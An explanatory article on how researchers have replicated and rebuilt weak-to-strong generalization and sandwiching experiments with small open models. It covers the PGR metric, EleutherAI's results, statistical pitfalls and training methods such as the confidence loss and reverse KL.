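# Small-model replications of weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

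## The oversight problem and the two experimental designs

Weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching are two experimental designs for studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model is trained on its predictions, including the mistakes. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts try to get good work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and OpenAI introduced the weak-to-strong design in December 2023. Researchers outside the big laboratories, and later some inside them, have since run both kinds of experiment with open models small enough for a modest budget.

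### A supervisor who cannot check the work

In their talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*, about their research at OpenAI, Burns and Izmailov (2024) explained the oversight problem with the example of someone who has never programmed asking a model to write code. The code seems to work, but the person has no sound basis for giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An experienced programmer would do better, but only up to a point. The paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could say with confidence whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

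Human ratings matter because developers train models with them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core method for shaping assistants such as ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses. Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing responses can't tell good code from bad, their mistakes pass into the reward model and then into the assistant. A mild form of this problem already exists. According to Burns and Izmailov, OpenAI increasingly needs specialists, such as programmers, to judge what its models produce.

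One response is to strengthen the supervisor, for example by having a model criticise another model's output or by breaking a hard judgement into easier pieces. Sandwiching experiments test whether such help works. The other response is to leave the supervisor weak and look for training methods that get the model to do the task properly despite faulty labels. Weak-to-strong experiments measure how well such methods can work.

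### Weak labels for a strong student

In 2023 no model outperformed people in every area, so nobody could directly study how people would supervise one that did. Burns and colleagues instead had a small model supervise a larger one. Because the larger model worked on ordinary tasks, people knew the right answers and could score the results.

A base model is a language model that has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a vast collection, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. Correct answers supplied with those examples are called ground-truth labels.

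1. Fine-tune a small base model on ground-truth labels, using half of the dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor predict the answers for the other half, which it did not train on. These predictions are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large base model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. If the researchers use the ordinary loss and add nothing to it, the procedure is plain fine-tuning, which the paper calls naive.
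4. Fine-tune the same large base model on ground-truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the model can do on the task when nothing holds it back.

Splitting the data matters because a model does better on examples it has trained on, so labeling those examples would make the supervisor look more accurate than it is. Burns and colleagues also kept items built on the same question on the same side of the split. On their language tasks the weak labels were soft, meaning that the supervisor passed on its probabilities (say, 0.8 that an answer is correct) rather than just a yes or no.

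Any hope that the student will outperform its teacher rests on pretraining. Training on the weak labels rewards the student for agreeing with them, and Burns and Izmailov pointed out that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation it would reproduce the supervisor's predictions, including the errors. But a large model that has read a great deal of science already has some internal grasp of what makes an answer to a science question correct, and the weak labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. With limited data and short training, the student can learn which ability to use before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

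Training length is an experimental variable. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling runs with a supervisor much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data.

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

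Suppose a supervisor scores 0.70 on the test set, a student trained on its labels scores 0.78, and the ceiling is 0.86. The student has closed 0.08 of the 0.16 gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

The PGR doesn't show how large the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is. A supervisor at 0.70, a student at 0.71 and a ceiling of 0.72 also give 0.5, but one percentage point of noise in the student's score would move the PGR to 0 or 1. Values above 1 can occur in practice, and Izmailov attributed them to random noise. If researchers train the ceiling model badly, its score will be too low, and the same student will seem to have recovered more of the gap.

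### What plain fine-tuning recovered

Burns and colleagues ran the design on base models from the GPT-4 family, a private series whose largest model took roughly ten million times as much computing to pretrain as its smallest. Their phrase "GPT-2-level" refers to a small model in that series, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, and not to the publicly downloadable GPT-2.

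The broadest test covered 22 public language datasets on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and text sentiment. The researchers converted each dataset to yes-or-no classification. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to accept or reject. They also balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%.

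On these tasks, when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. In an example from Burns and Izmailov, the GPT-2-level model reached about 62% accuracy with correct labels and GPT-4 about 90%, so recovering half the gap would put the student near 76%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

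The headline figure of about half is hard to reconcile with a later one in the same paper, if both describe roughly the same pair of models. Burns and colleagues later give a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. That figure is the baseline for their confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions where they differ from the weak labels. Perhaps "GPT-2-level" included somewhat larger supervisors as well. Either way, a replicator has no single number to match at the widest gaps. The firmer claims concern direction, namely that students beat their supervisors almost everywhere and that bigger students recover more of the performance gap on language tasks.

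The second of those trends reversed on chess puzzles, where PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. In this task, the model reads the moves that led to a position and has to write out the best next move, rather than accept or reject a proposed answer. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. In some cases, training a strong student on a much weaker supervisor's labels left it worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, which could already play because its pretraining data included chess games.

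Reward modelling is the task closest to what developers do in practice, and it gave the poorest results. The data came from comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, each with a dialogue, two candidate responses and a human judgement of which was better. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded from this that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. A couple of months later, Burns and Izmailov still had no satisfying explanation for why students did so much worse on reward modelling than on the language tasks.

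Part of the difference between tasks could come from the training recipe, since the length of training can matter a lot. The language models trained for two epochs, with early stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels. The chess models trained for five epochs and the reward models for one, both without early stopping.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, the older design, is named for the model's position between non-experts, who cannot do the task well, and experts, who can do it better than the model currently does. The model appears to have the knowledge to do the task well but does not reliably do so. Researchers look for a procedure that lets the non-experts, without the experts' help, get the model to perform as well as it would with that help.

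In translation, for example, researchers first fine-tune a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both, which sets the standard. They then start again with people who know only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other. These people may ask the model to explain its choices, split a passage among themselves, or use a second model to look things up. The experts must stay out of this second round of training entirely, because if any of their judgements leak in, the experiment no longer shows what non-experts can achieve.

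Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching, citing Cotra's proposal. The parts line up closely. The weak supervisor takes the non-expert's place, the strong student is the model in the middle, and the ceiling, trained on ground-truth labels, corresponds to the version of the model that the experts trained. Both designs also depend on choosing a task where somebody knows the right answers and withholding those answers until scoring.

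The two designs differ in what the supervisor can do. The non-expert in a sandwiching experiment can question the model, ask for help, notice a contradiction and change their mind. The weak supervisor only provides labels and never sees the student's work. A good sandwiching result is therefore evidence for a method of assisting people, whereas a good weak-to-strong result is evidence that a pretrained model generalizes well from bad labels. Sandwiching also uses human supervisors, who make the kinds of errors that ultimately matter but are slow and expensive to study. Weak-to-strong experiments use two models, so a researcher can quickly test any pairing on any labelled dataset.

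Researchers can also combine the two designs by keeping the back-and-forth of sandwiching but replacing the non-expert with a deliberately limited model. This is known as artificial sandwiching, and it makes the design available to people who cannot afford a human study like the one Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022.

### Repeating an experiment and rebuilding it

To encourage others to extend the weak-to-strong work, OpenAI released open-source code with its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), and launched a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, as well as one-year fellowships of $150,000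 for graduate students. Burns and Izmailov reported in their talk that the programme had received many thousands of applications.

Outsiders could not run the same experiment again, because the GPT-4-family base models and the preference data behind the reward-modelling result were private. Even results on the language tasks, which use public datasets, are hard to compare closely. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so someone who gets a PGR of 0.3 on a particular set of science questions cannot look up what OpenAI got on it.

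The released code does not close the gap, and OpenAI did not claim that it does. In the README of the repository, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the developers describe the code as a re-implementation for binary classification tasks, warn that they have not tested it well, and note that its settings differ from the paper's. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results if the models differ a lot in size and the user averages over several random seeds. Both conditions make replication more expensive, which matters for anyone on a small budget.

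The repository's plotting notebook includes four sizes of GPT-2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. In OpenAI's language, chess and reward-modelling experiments, the supervisor and student came from the same model series and had the same pretraining data. With the notebook's models, a GPT-2 supervisor may well be paired with a Qwen student, which has a different architecture and different pretraining data.

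Given a list of models, the code trains each model once on correct labels and once on the weak labels from each model up to and including itself in the list. For one dataset and one random seed, two models take five training runs and the full list of seven takes 35. The notebook calculates PGR by the formula given above and leaves out any pair in which the supervisor outscored the larger model, since there is then no gap to recover. Running the experiments from the released code is not straightforward, according to *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a guide for beginners who want to run the language and vision experiments.

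A direct repeat would use the same models, data and settings as the original and check whether the same numbers come out. A rebuild keeps the design but uses other models, usually other data, and often a different training recipe. Nearly all the work on small models consists of rebuilds. The main exception available to outsiders is a side experiment on images, which has separate code in the repository. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplies weak labels for DINO models, which were trained on images without labels. AlexNet scores 56.6% on the ImageNet benchmark. A student built on the larger DINO model reaches 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. Anyone can check this result because the models and images are public. Only OpenAI could do a direct repeat of the GPT-4 experiments, and it has since dissolved the superalignment team that produced the paper, as The Next Web's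 *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reported in 2026.

If a rebuild finds no weak-to-strong generalization, that doesn't refute OpenAI's figures, because the cause may be the rebuild's models, dataset or number of passes through the data. If it does find the effect, that is stronger evidence in one respect than a direct repeat would give, because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private series of models. But the result also depends on the rebuilder's choices, many of which are determined by cost. For one later rebuild, Anthropic used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as supervisor and one with four billion as student. The two differed enough in ability to leave a gap worth recovering, the smaller one still did better than chance on the chosen tasks, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

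## Repeating the basic result with open models

The basic claim to replicate is that a student model trained on a smaller model's labels scores higher than the smaller model. In 2024 the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops and studies open language models, tested this claim on 25 datasets. Other researchers have run OpenAI's released code on small public models or written their own versions, and some of their student models did no better than the smaller models that supervised them.

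### EleutherAI's replication

The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. Unlike OpenAI's pairs, the two models come from different companies.

EleutherAI's two models are also fairly close in size by OpenAI's standards. To estimate where the pair would fall in OpenAI's results, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has around two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On the second assumption, Llama 3 8B took about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor. OpenAI's models spanned a factor of about ten million in pretraining compute.

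The team divided each dataset into four parts:

- a weak training set with correct labels, for training the supervisor
- a strong training set, which the supervisor labels and the student learns from
- a validation set, also with the supervisor's labels, for deciding when to stop training the student
- a test set with correct labels, for scoring every model.

Using the supervisor's labels for validation matters because people overseeing a model that knows more than they do would have no answer key for deciding when to stop training it.

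To save memory, the team fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a language model's matrices. LoRA keeps those numbers fixed and learns a small correction to add to selected matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices whose width, called the rank, was eight in this experiment. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

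LoRA's small correction limits how far the student can move from its pretrained state, which could conceivably keep the student from absorbing its supervisor's mistakes and so raise PGR by itself. Burns and colleagues had tried LoRA for that purpose and found no improvement at any rank, so LoRA is unlikely to explain EleutherAI's result.

All models trained for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32. The code processed one example at a time and added up the gradients from each batch before updating the model, which is slow but lets a large model train on a GPU with less memory.

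EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On a yes-or-no task, this is the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The team also used AUC against the supervisor's labels on the validation set to decide when to stop training the student.

The 25 datasets were the 22 from OpenAI's language experiments, two additions, and a second version of SciQ, a set of science questions used both with and without a supporting passage. On four of the datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, so there was no performance gap to recover. Three of these come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, and the other is OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Scores that high are surprising from a half-billion-parameter model, and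 may mean that something in the format of the examples revealed the answers.

PGR was above 0 on all of the other 21 datasets. If the student were no better than its supervisor and noise decided which came out ahead, the chance of 21 wins out of 21 would be about one in two million. The datasets aren't fully independent, since two of them are versions of SciQ, but a lucky streak is still very unlikely. This consistency matters because EleutherAI did not report how many random seeds it used. It also did not report what the runs cost.

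By default, the team trained its students with the confidence loss, giving equal weight to the supervisor's labels and the student's own predictions, so the 21 positive results are not quite a test of plain fine-tuning. But EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a difference between this and the ordinary loss, so plain fine-tuning would probably have given positive results on most of the same datasets.

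### Running OpenAI's code on small models

Burns and colleagues released code with settings for eight open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen-72B. By default, the main script uses SciQ, splits up to 20,000 training examples evenly between the supervisor and the student, and trains each model for two epochs with the ordinary loss.

Some differences from the paper's settings are visible in the code. The paper's language experiments stopped training early, but the released script trains for the full two epochs and tests the model once, at the end. The learning rates, which control how much each batch changes the model, are marked "not particularly tuned" in a comment.

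The script also saves computing by training each model on correct labels only once, using the first half of the data. That model serves both as a supervisor for larger students and as the ceiling for students of its own size. Students train on the second half, so a student and its ceiling learn from different examples. Some of the difference between their scores may come from the examples rather than the quality of the labels. An older script in the same repository trains the ceiling on the second half, which makes the comparison closer.

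The author of a beginner's guide to the code rented one RTX A6000, a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, from a cloud provider. The guide recommends at least 60 gigabytes of disk space and treats the card's memory as the main limit on most of the experiments. Newer versions of the supporting software cause the code to fail, so the reader first has to change one line of the training file. After that, a single command carries out five training runs with GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. The author got these results:

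| Model trained | Source of its labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Correct answers | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 medium | Correct answers | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | 0.689 |

The larger student beat the smaller supervisor by 0.005, out of a gap of 0.049, so its PGR was about 0.1. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so the gain amounts to five questions. The standard error on a score near 65% is about 1.5 percentage points, three times the gain. The two runs in which a model learned from its own labels also give a sense of the noise, since the score rose by 0.002 in one and fell by 0.010 in the other.

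This run isn't evidence against weak-to-strong generalization, because it has neither the large difference in model size nor the several seeds that the README calls for. It mainly confirms that the software works.

A proper test requires more hardware. According to comments in the code, users probably can't run Qwen-7B or anything larger without many graphics cards, and Qwen-72B would fill about 60 gigabytes on each of eight cards. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the code's default settings, with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors and Qwen-14B as the student, and ran everything on one machine with eight A100 data-centre cards. The experiment is small compared with OpenAI's, but it requires far more hardware than a single rented card.

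### Students that did not beat their supervisors

Some models are too small for the experiment to mean much. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tested pairs from EleutherAI's Pythia series, and also used OpenAI's code and setup on SciQ. It combined several weak supervisors to improve on plain fine-tuning, and did so consistently except where the models were too small to learn anything meaningful about the task. If a supervisor is barely above chance, its labels carry almost no information, and if the larger model can't learn the task even from correct answers, it has no hidden ability to bring out.

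At the other extreme, the supervisor may already be as good as the student. In one pairing, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses Mistral-7B to supervise Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. The supervisor scored 0.894 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and the ceiling was 0.891. On an ethics dataset, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling was 0.865. The study treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

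Failures are more worrying when the student clearly has room to improve. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor learned its task on one kind of data and then labelled another. Plain fine-tuning on those labels usually recovered less of the student's ability than it did without the shift, and PGR was sometimes negative, meaning the student ended up worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI's replication could not have detected this because its supervisor and student learned from parts of the same dataset. Someone overseeing a model on work beyond their own experience would be closer to the case with the shift.

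*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. The paper gives a statistical explanation, which holds within its theoretical framework. If the weak labels are systematically wrong, a student trained on them won't converge on the right answer, however many labels it gets. A student can still beat its supervisor without converging on the right answer, as EleutherAI's did.

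### How a small gap distorts PGR

When the supervisor scores 0.72 and the ceiling is 0.74, each change of 0.01 in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. If the ceiling were 0.92, the same change would move PGR by only 0.05.

In general, an error of *e* in the student's score changes PGR by *e*/*g*, where *g* is the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores contain errors too. If the three errors are independent and of typical size σ, and *p* is the true PGR, then the typical error in PGR is approximately

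(σ/*g*) × √(1 + *p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For a PGR of 0.5 and accuracies around 73%, this gives:

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Typical error in PGR, 1,000 test items | Typical error in PGR, 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

These figures are approximate, because errors partly cancel when all three models answer the same test questions, while differences between training runs add noise that a larger test set can't remove. Even so, a single PGR figure is almost uninformative when the gap is two points and the test set has a thousand questions.

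Published results show that PGR is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) trains Llama 3 70B on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the supervisor. A new training method raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 7% to 120%. These figures imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the ceiling was about 80.4%, so each point of accuracy was worth about 18 points of PGR. With a pair of DeepSeek models, accuracy on the same benchmark rose more, from 62.39% to 72.94%, but PGR rose only from 51% to 90% because the gap was about 27 points.

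A PGR of 120% also means that the student scored higher than its ceiling model, which might have done better with a different training recipe. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.76, and a well-trained ceiling model 0.85, giving a PGR of 0.4. If the researchers stop training the ceiling model too soon and it reaches only 0.80, the same student has a PGR of 0.6. EleutherAI describes its stopping rule as applying to "strong models", which may include the ceiling model. If so, the team decided when to stop training the ceiling model based on its agreement with weak labels, which could have lowered its score and raised the PGR.

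PGR can be badly misleading when the supervisor beats the ceiling. With the Mistral-7B supervisor at 0.894 and the Llama 3 ceiling at 0.891, a student scoring 0.890 would be worse than both. Its PGR would be −0.004 divided by −0.003, or 1.33, which would normally mean that the student had beaten the ceiling.

### Accuracy, AUC and averages

OpenAI scored its language models by accuracy and EleutherAI used AUC, so their PGRs are not directly comparable. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between yes and no, while AUC depends only on how well the model ranks the examples. If a model gives two "yes" examples scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two "no" examples 0.55 and 0.2, its ranking is perfect and its AUC is 1. But a cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies one "no" example, so its accuracy is 75%.

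A student could therefore raise its accuracy just by correcting a supervisor's tendency to predict yes too often. EleutherAI's AUC results don't have this weakness, because a student has to rank the examples better than its supervisor to get a positive PGR. EleutherAI's 21 positive results are therefore somewhat more convincing than 21 positive results measured by accuracy would be. Its code saves both scores, so anyone who reruns the experiment can compare them.

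The rule for leaving out results also affects the figures. EleutherAI dropped datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, and had little choice, since a PGR computed from gaps of less than 0.001 would be mostly noise. Burns and colleagues' plotting notebook drops pairs in which the supervisor beat the larger model. This avoids the false success described above but keeps pairs that are too close to compare. If two models have exactly equal ability, noise will put the supervisor ahead in about half of the experiments, which the notebook discards. It keeps the rest, where the larger model is slightly ahead by chance and the PGR is computed from a tiny, meaningless gap. Requiring a minimum gap, chosen before the runs, would work better.

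Tiny gaps are also why researchers tend to report medians. If five datasets give PGRs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −4, the median is 0.3 and the mean is −0.56. The median better describes a typical dataset here, but it would still be 0.3 if the student had also failed badly on the dataset that gave 0.2. OpenAI's main language results are medians across tasks. The notebook takes a median across all the pairs of models it keeps, which combines close and distant pairs in one number.

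Another option is to divide the student's total gain across all datasets by the total gap. Suppose a student gains 0.02 on each of two datasets, one with a gap of 0.02 and the other with a gap of 0.20. The PGRs are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.18, which more fairly reflects how much of the missing performance the student recovered. Because these choices matter so much, a replication should report the three underlying scores for each dataset alongside the PGR.

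### Overfitting to the supervisor

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a student can also learn the supervisor's systematic errors and repeat them on new examples.

EleutherAI compared training on weak labels to Bayesian reasoning, in which a learner weighs new evidence against its prior beliefs. The weak labels come from the supervisor's rules of thumb, so they are stronger evidence for those rules than for the truth, but pretraining gives the student a prior that favours the truth.

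Burns and colleagues found signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. Students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on 70% of the examples, so a student that agrees on 80% must be copying at least a third of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate and were trained without early stopping. That is encouraging for larger models, but it suggests that replications with small students may see more copying.

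On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student scored best on the correct answers gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. With a supervisor at 62% accuracy and a ceiling at 90%, that is a gain of about four points of accuracy. Stopping according to the weak labels raised PGR by roughly five points. On the reward-modelling task, stopping by the correct answers typically added only around five points of PGR.

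Using the correct answers to decide when to stop training is cheating, as the OpenAI team pointed out, because anyone with those answers could train on them directly. It also slightly overstates the student's performance, since the highest of many noisy test scores is likely to be a lucky one. The result is still a useful measure of how much performance the student reaches and then loses.

A replication's stopping rule can shift its performance gap recovered (PGR) by several points. If the effect is as large on small models, OpenAI's released code, which has no early stopping, should give a PGR about five points lower than the paper's method for this reason alone. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the PGR, and readers can't tell this has happened unless the write-up describes the stopping rule.

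Too little training data can also prevent a student from beating its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a weak, simple neural network on 5,000 correctly labelled examples, then used it to label data for a stronger one. With 75 of these weakly labelled examples, the student fitted its training labels perfectly but scored about the same as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000, it beat the supervisor. However, in discussing overfitting, OpenAI argued that a student with unlimited data would simply copy its supervisor. The gain may therefore appear only at intermediate dataset sizes, which could differ for every task and model. Replications that find no effect at one dataset size should test others before drawing a conclusion.

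### How much the replications confirm

The evidence that students can beat their supervisors is strong for yes-or-no language tasks with a modest gap in model size. As long as the ceiling is above the supervisor, a poorly trained ceiling can inflate PGR but can't make it positive unless the student outscored the supervisor. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 usable datasets, using public models from two companies, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's private models. The failures under distribution shift show that the result depends on the supervisor labelling the kind of data it was trained on.

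The replications do much less to confirm the size of the effect. OpenAI's finding that students recover about half the gap came from much larger models with a wider difference in compute, and it was measured in accuracy rather than AUC. EleutherAI used only one pair of models, so it couldn't test whether larger students recover more, and its results on language datasets can't settle anything about chess.

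Later papers have built on both setups. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) follows EleutherAI's approach with 12 pairs of open models and 15 tasks, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *EnsemW2S* use OpenAI's code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses another small Qwen supervisor. In that work, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for a four-billion-parameter student and recovered 23% of the gap.

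## Training methods that were meant to improve the result

Plain fine-tuning usually doesn't close the whole gap between supervisor and ceiling, partly because the student also learns its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried about a dozen remedies, and three gave clear gains: a confidence loss on the language datasets, bootstrapping on chess, and generative fine-tuning on reward modelling. Researchers using small open models have since tested the confidence loss several times and proposed their own methods. The gains have mostly been a few points of accuracy.

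### The confidence loss

In plain fine-tuning, the target for each training example is the weak label. The confidence loss blends that label with the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened student prediction

Hardening means turning the student's probability into a flat 0 or 1, and α sets how much the student's answer counts. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The prediction hardens to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The ordinary loss would pull the student towards 0.3, which is a "no", while the confidence loss pulls it only towards 0.65, which is still a "yes". The strength of the pull on the student's raw output equals the distance between prediction and target, so the confidence loss reduces it from 0.5 to 0.15.

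Burns and colleagues hardened predictions with a cut-off set in each batch so that exactly half came out as "yes", rather than a fixed cut-off of 0.5. This suited their datasets, which they had already balanced. Without such a rule, a student rewarded for confidence could do well by giving the same answer to everything, and they got poor results from related losses when they left out the balancing. They also raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

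The cut-off is hard to compute with limited memory because it needs a whole batch of predictions at once. EleutherAI processed one example at a time to save memory, so it used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions instead.

The confidence loss raised OpenAI's median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. The large gain is more credible than most results for new methods because the team tuned its settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, so GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets were a fresh test. Students trained this way also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

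In EleutherAI's small-model test, with α at 0.5, the confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test of whether the average gain is above zero gave p = .135. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gains and losses by size, gave p = .079. Neither is significant at the usual .05 level.

The confidence loss won 16 of 21 comparisons, and a fair coin would do as well only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that account for the size of the differences give weaker evidence because the five defeats were fairly large. A Wilcoxon p-value of .079 implies that they had an average rank of about 15 out of 21, where 21 is the largest difference. The confidence loss usually won, but by less than it lost when it failed, so it is a doubtful default for a new dataset.

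This result is consistent with OpenAI's graph. On EleutherAI's assumptions about GPT-4's size, Llama 3 8B was pretrained with roughly 1/60,000 as much compute as GPT-4, and the confidence loss makes little difference in that part of the graph. OpenAI's figure of nearly 80% came from using GPT-4 as the student, so EleutherAI's experiment can't support or refute it.

The method might need a wide gap because a narrow one can leave the student right on barely more than half of its disagreements with the supervisor. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share *d* of the questions, and the student is right on a share *q* of those, the student's accuracy exceeds the supervisor's by *d* × (2*q* − 1). If a student at 72% and a supervisor at 70% disagree on a fifth of the questions, the student is right on only 55% of the disagreements,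 so backing it against the supervisor is little better than chance. If the student is at 85%, the supervisor is at 65% and they disagree on 30% of the questions, the student is right on 83% of the disagreements.

A second test with the same pair of models, in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), also found no gain. With about 650 weak labels, accuracy averaged over three datasets and three random seeds was 70% for the ordinary loss and 69% for the confidence loss, with error bars of two to three points. The baseline was reasonably well tuned, since Mallen and Belrose had chosen learning rates using correct labels on two datasets and stopped training early. They also work at EleutherAI, though, so this isn't a fully independent check.

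EleutherAI tried a variant that leaves the student's prediction unrounded, which turns the extra term into a penalty on the student's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a prediction of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. It wasn't convincingly better than the ordinary loss. Burns and colleagues had tried the same idea, and it generally did worse than their main confidence loss. They also got nothing useful from stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging the student's weights over training, adding random noise to the labels, or training the student to answer consistently when a question was rephrased. They did not tune these methods fully, so some might still work.

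### Reversing the loss

Another way to keep a student from copying mistakes is to change how the loss measures disagreement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proposed swapping the two sides of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With *w* for the weak label and *f* for the student's prediction, the two versions on a yes-or-no task are:

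forward KL = *w* log(*w*/*f*) + (1 − *w*) log((1 − *w*)/(1 − *f*))

reverse KL = *f* log(*f*/*w*) + (1 − *f*) log((1 − *f*)/(1 − *w*))

Training with forward KL is equivalent to training with the ordinary loss, because the two differ only by a term that the student can't affect.

Yao and colleagues motivate the swap with tasks that have many possible answers. Forward KL makes a student match the supervisor's whole spread of probabilities, including its unreliable guesses about unlikely answers, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers the supervisor favours. That explanation doesn't carry over well to their experiments, which have only two possible answers. But the formulas show another difference. Under forward KL, the pull on the student's raw output is *f* − *w*. Under reverse KL it is

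*f*(1 − *f*) × [log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) − log(*w*/(1 − *w*))]

The factor *f*(1 − *f*) shrinks towards zero as the student becomes certain. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the gradient on the student's logit is 0.50 under forward KL and 0.36 under reverse KL. With the student at 0.95, the gradients are 0.65 and 0.18. Reverse KL therefore has little effect on a confident student, much like the confidence loss, but it doesn't need a cut-off for each batch.

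Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL will beat its supervisor by at least the size of their disagreement, measured in KL divergence. The proof assumes that training changes only the student's last layer and that some setting of this layer gives exactly the right answers. They acknowledge that such assumptions may not hold for real language models.

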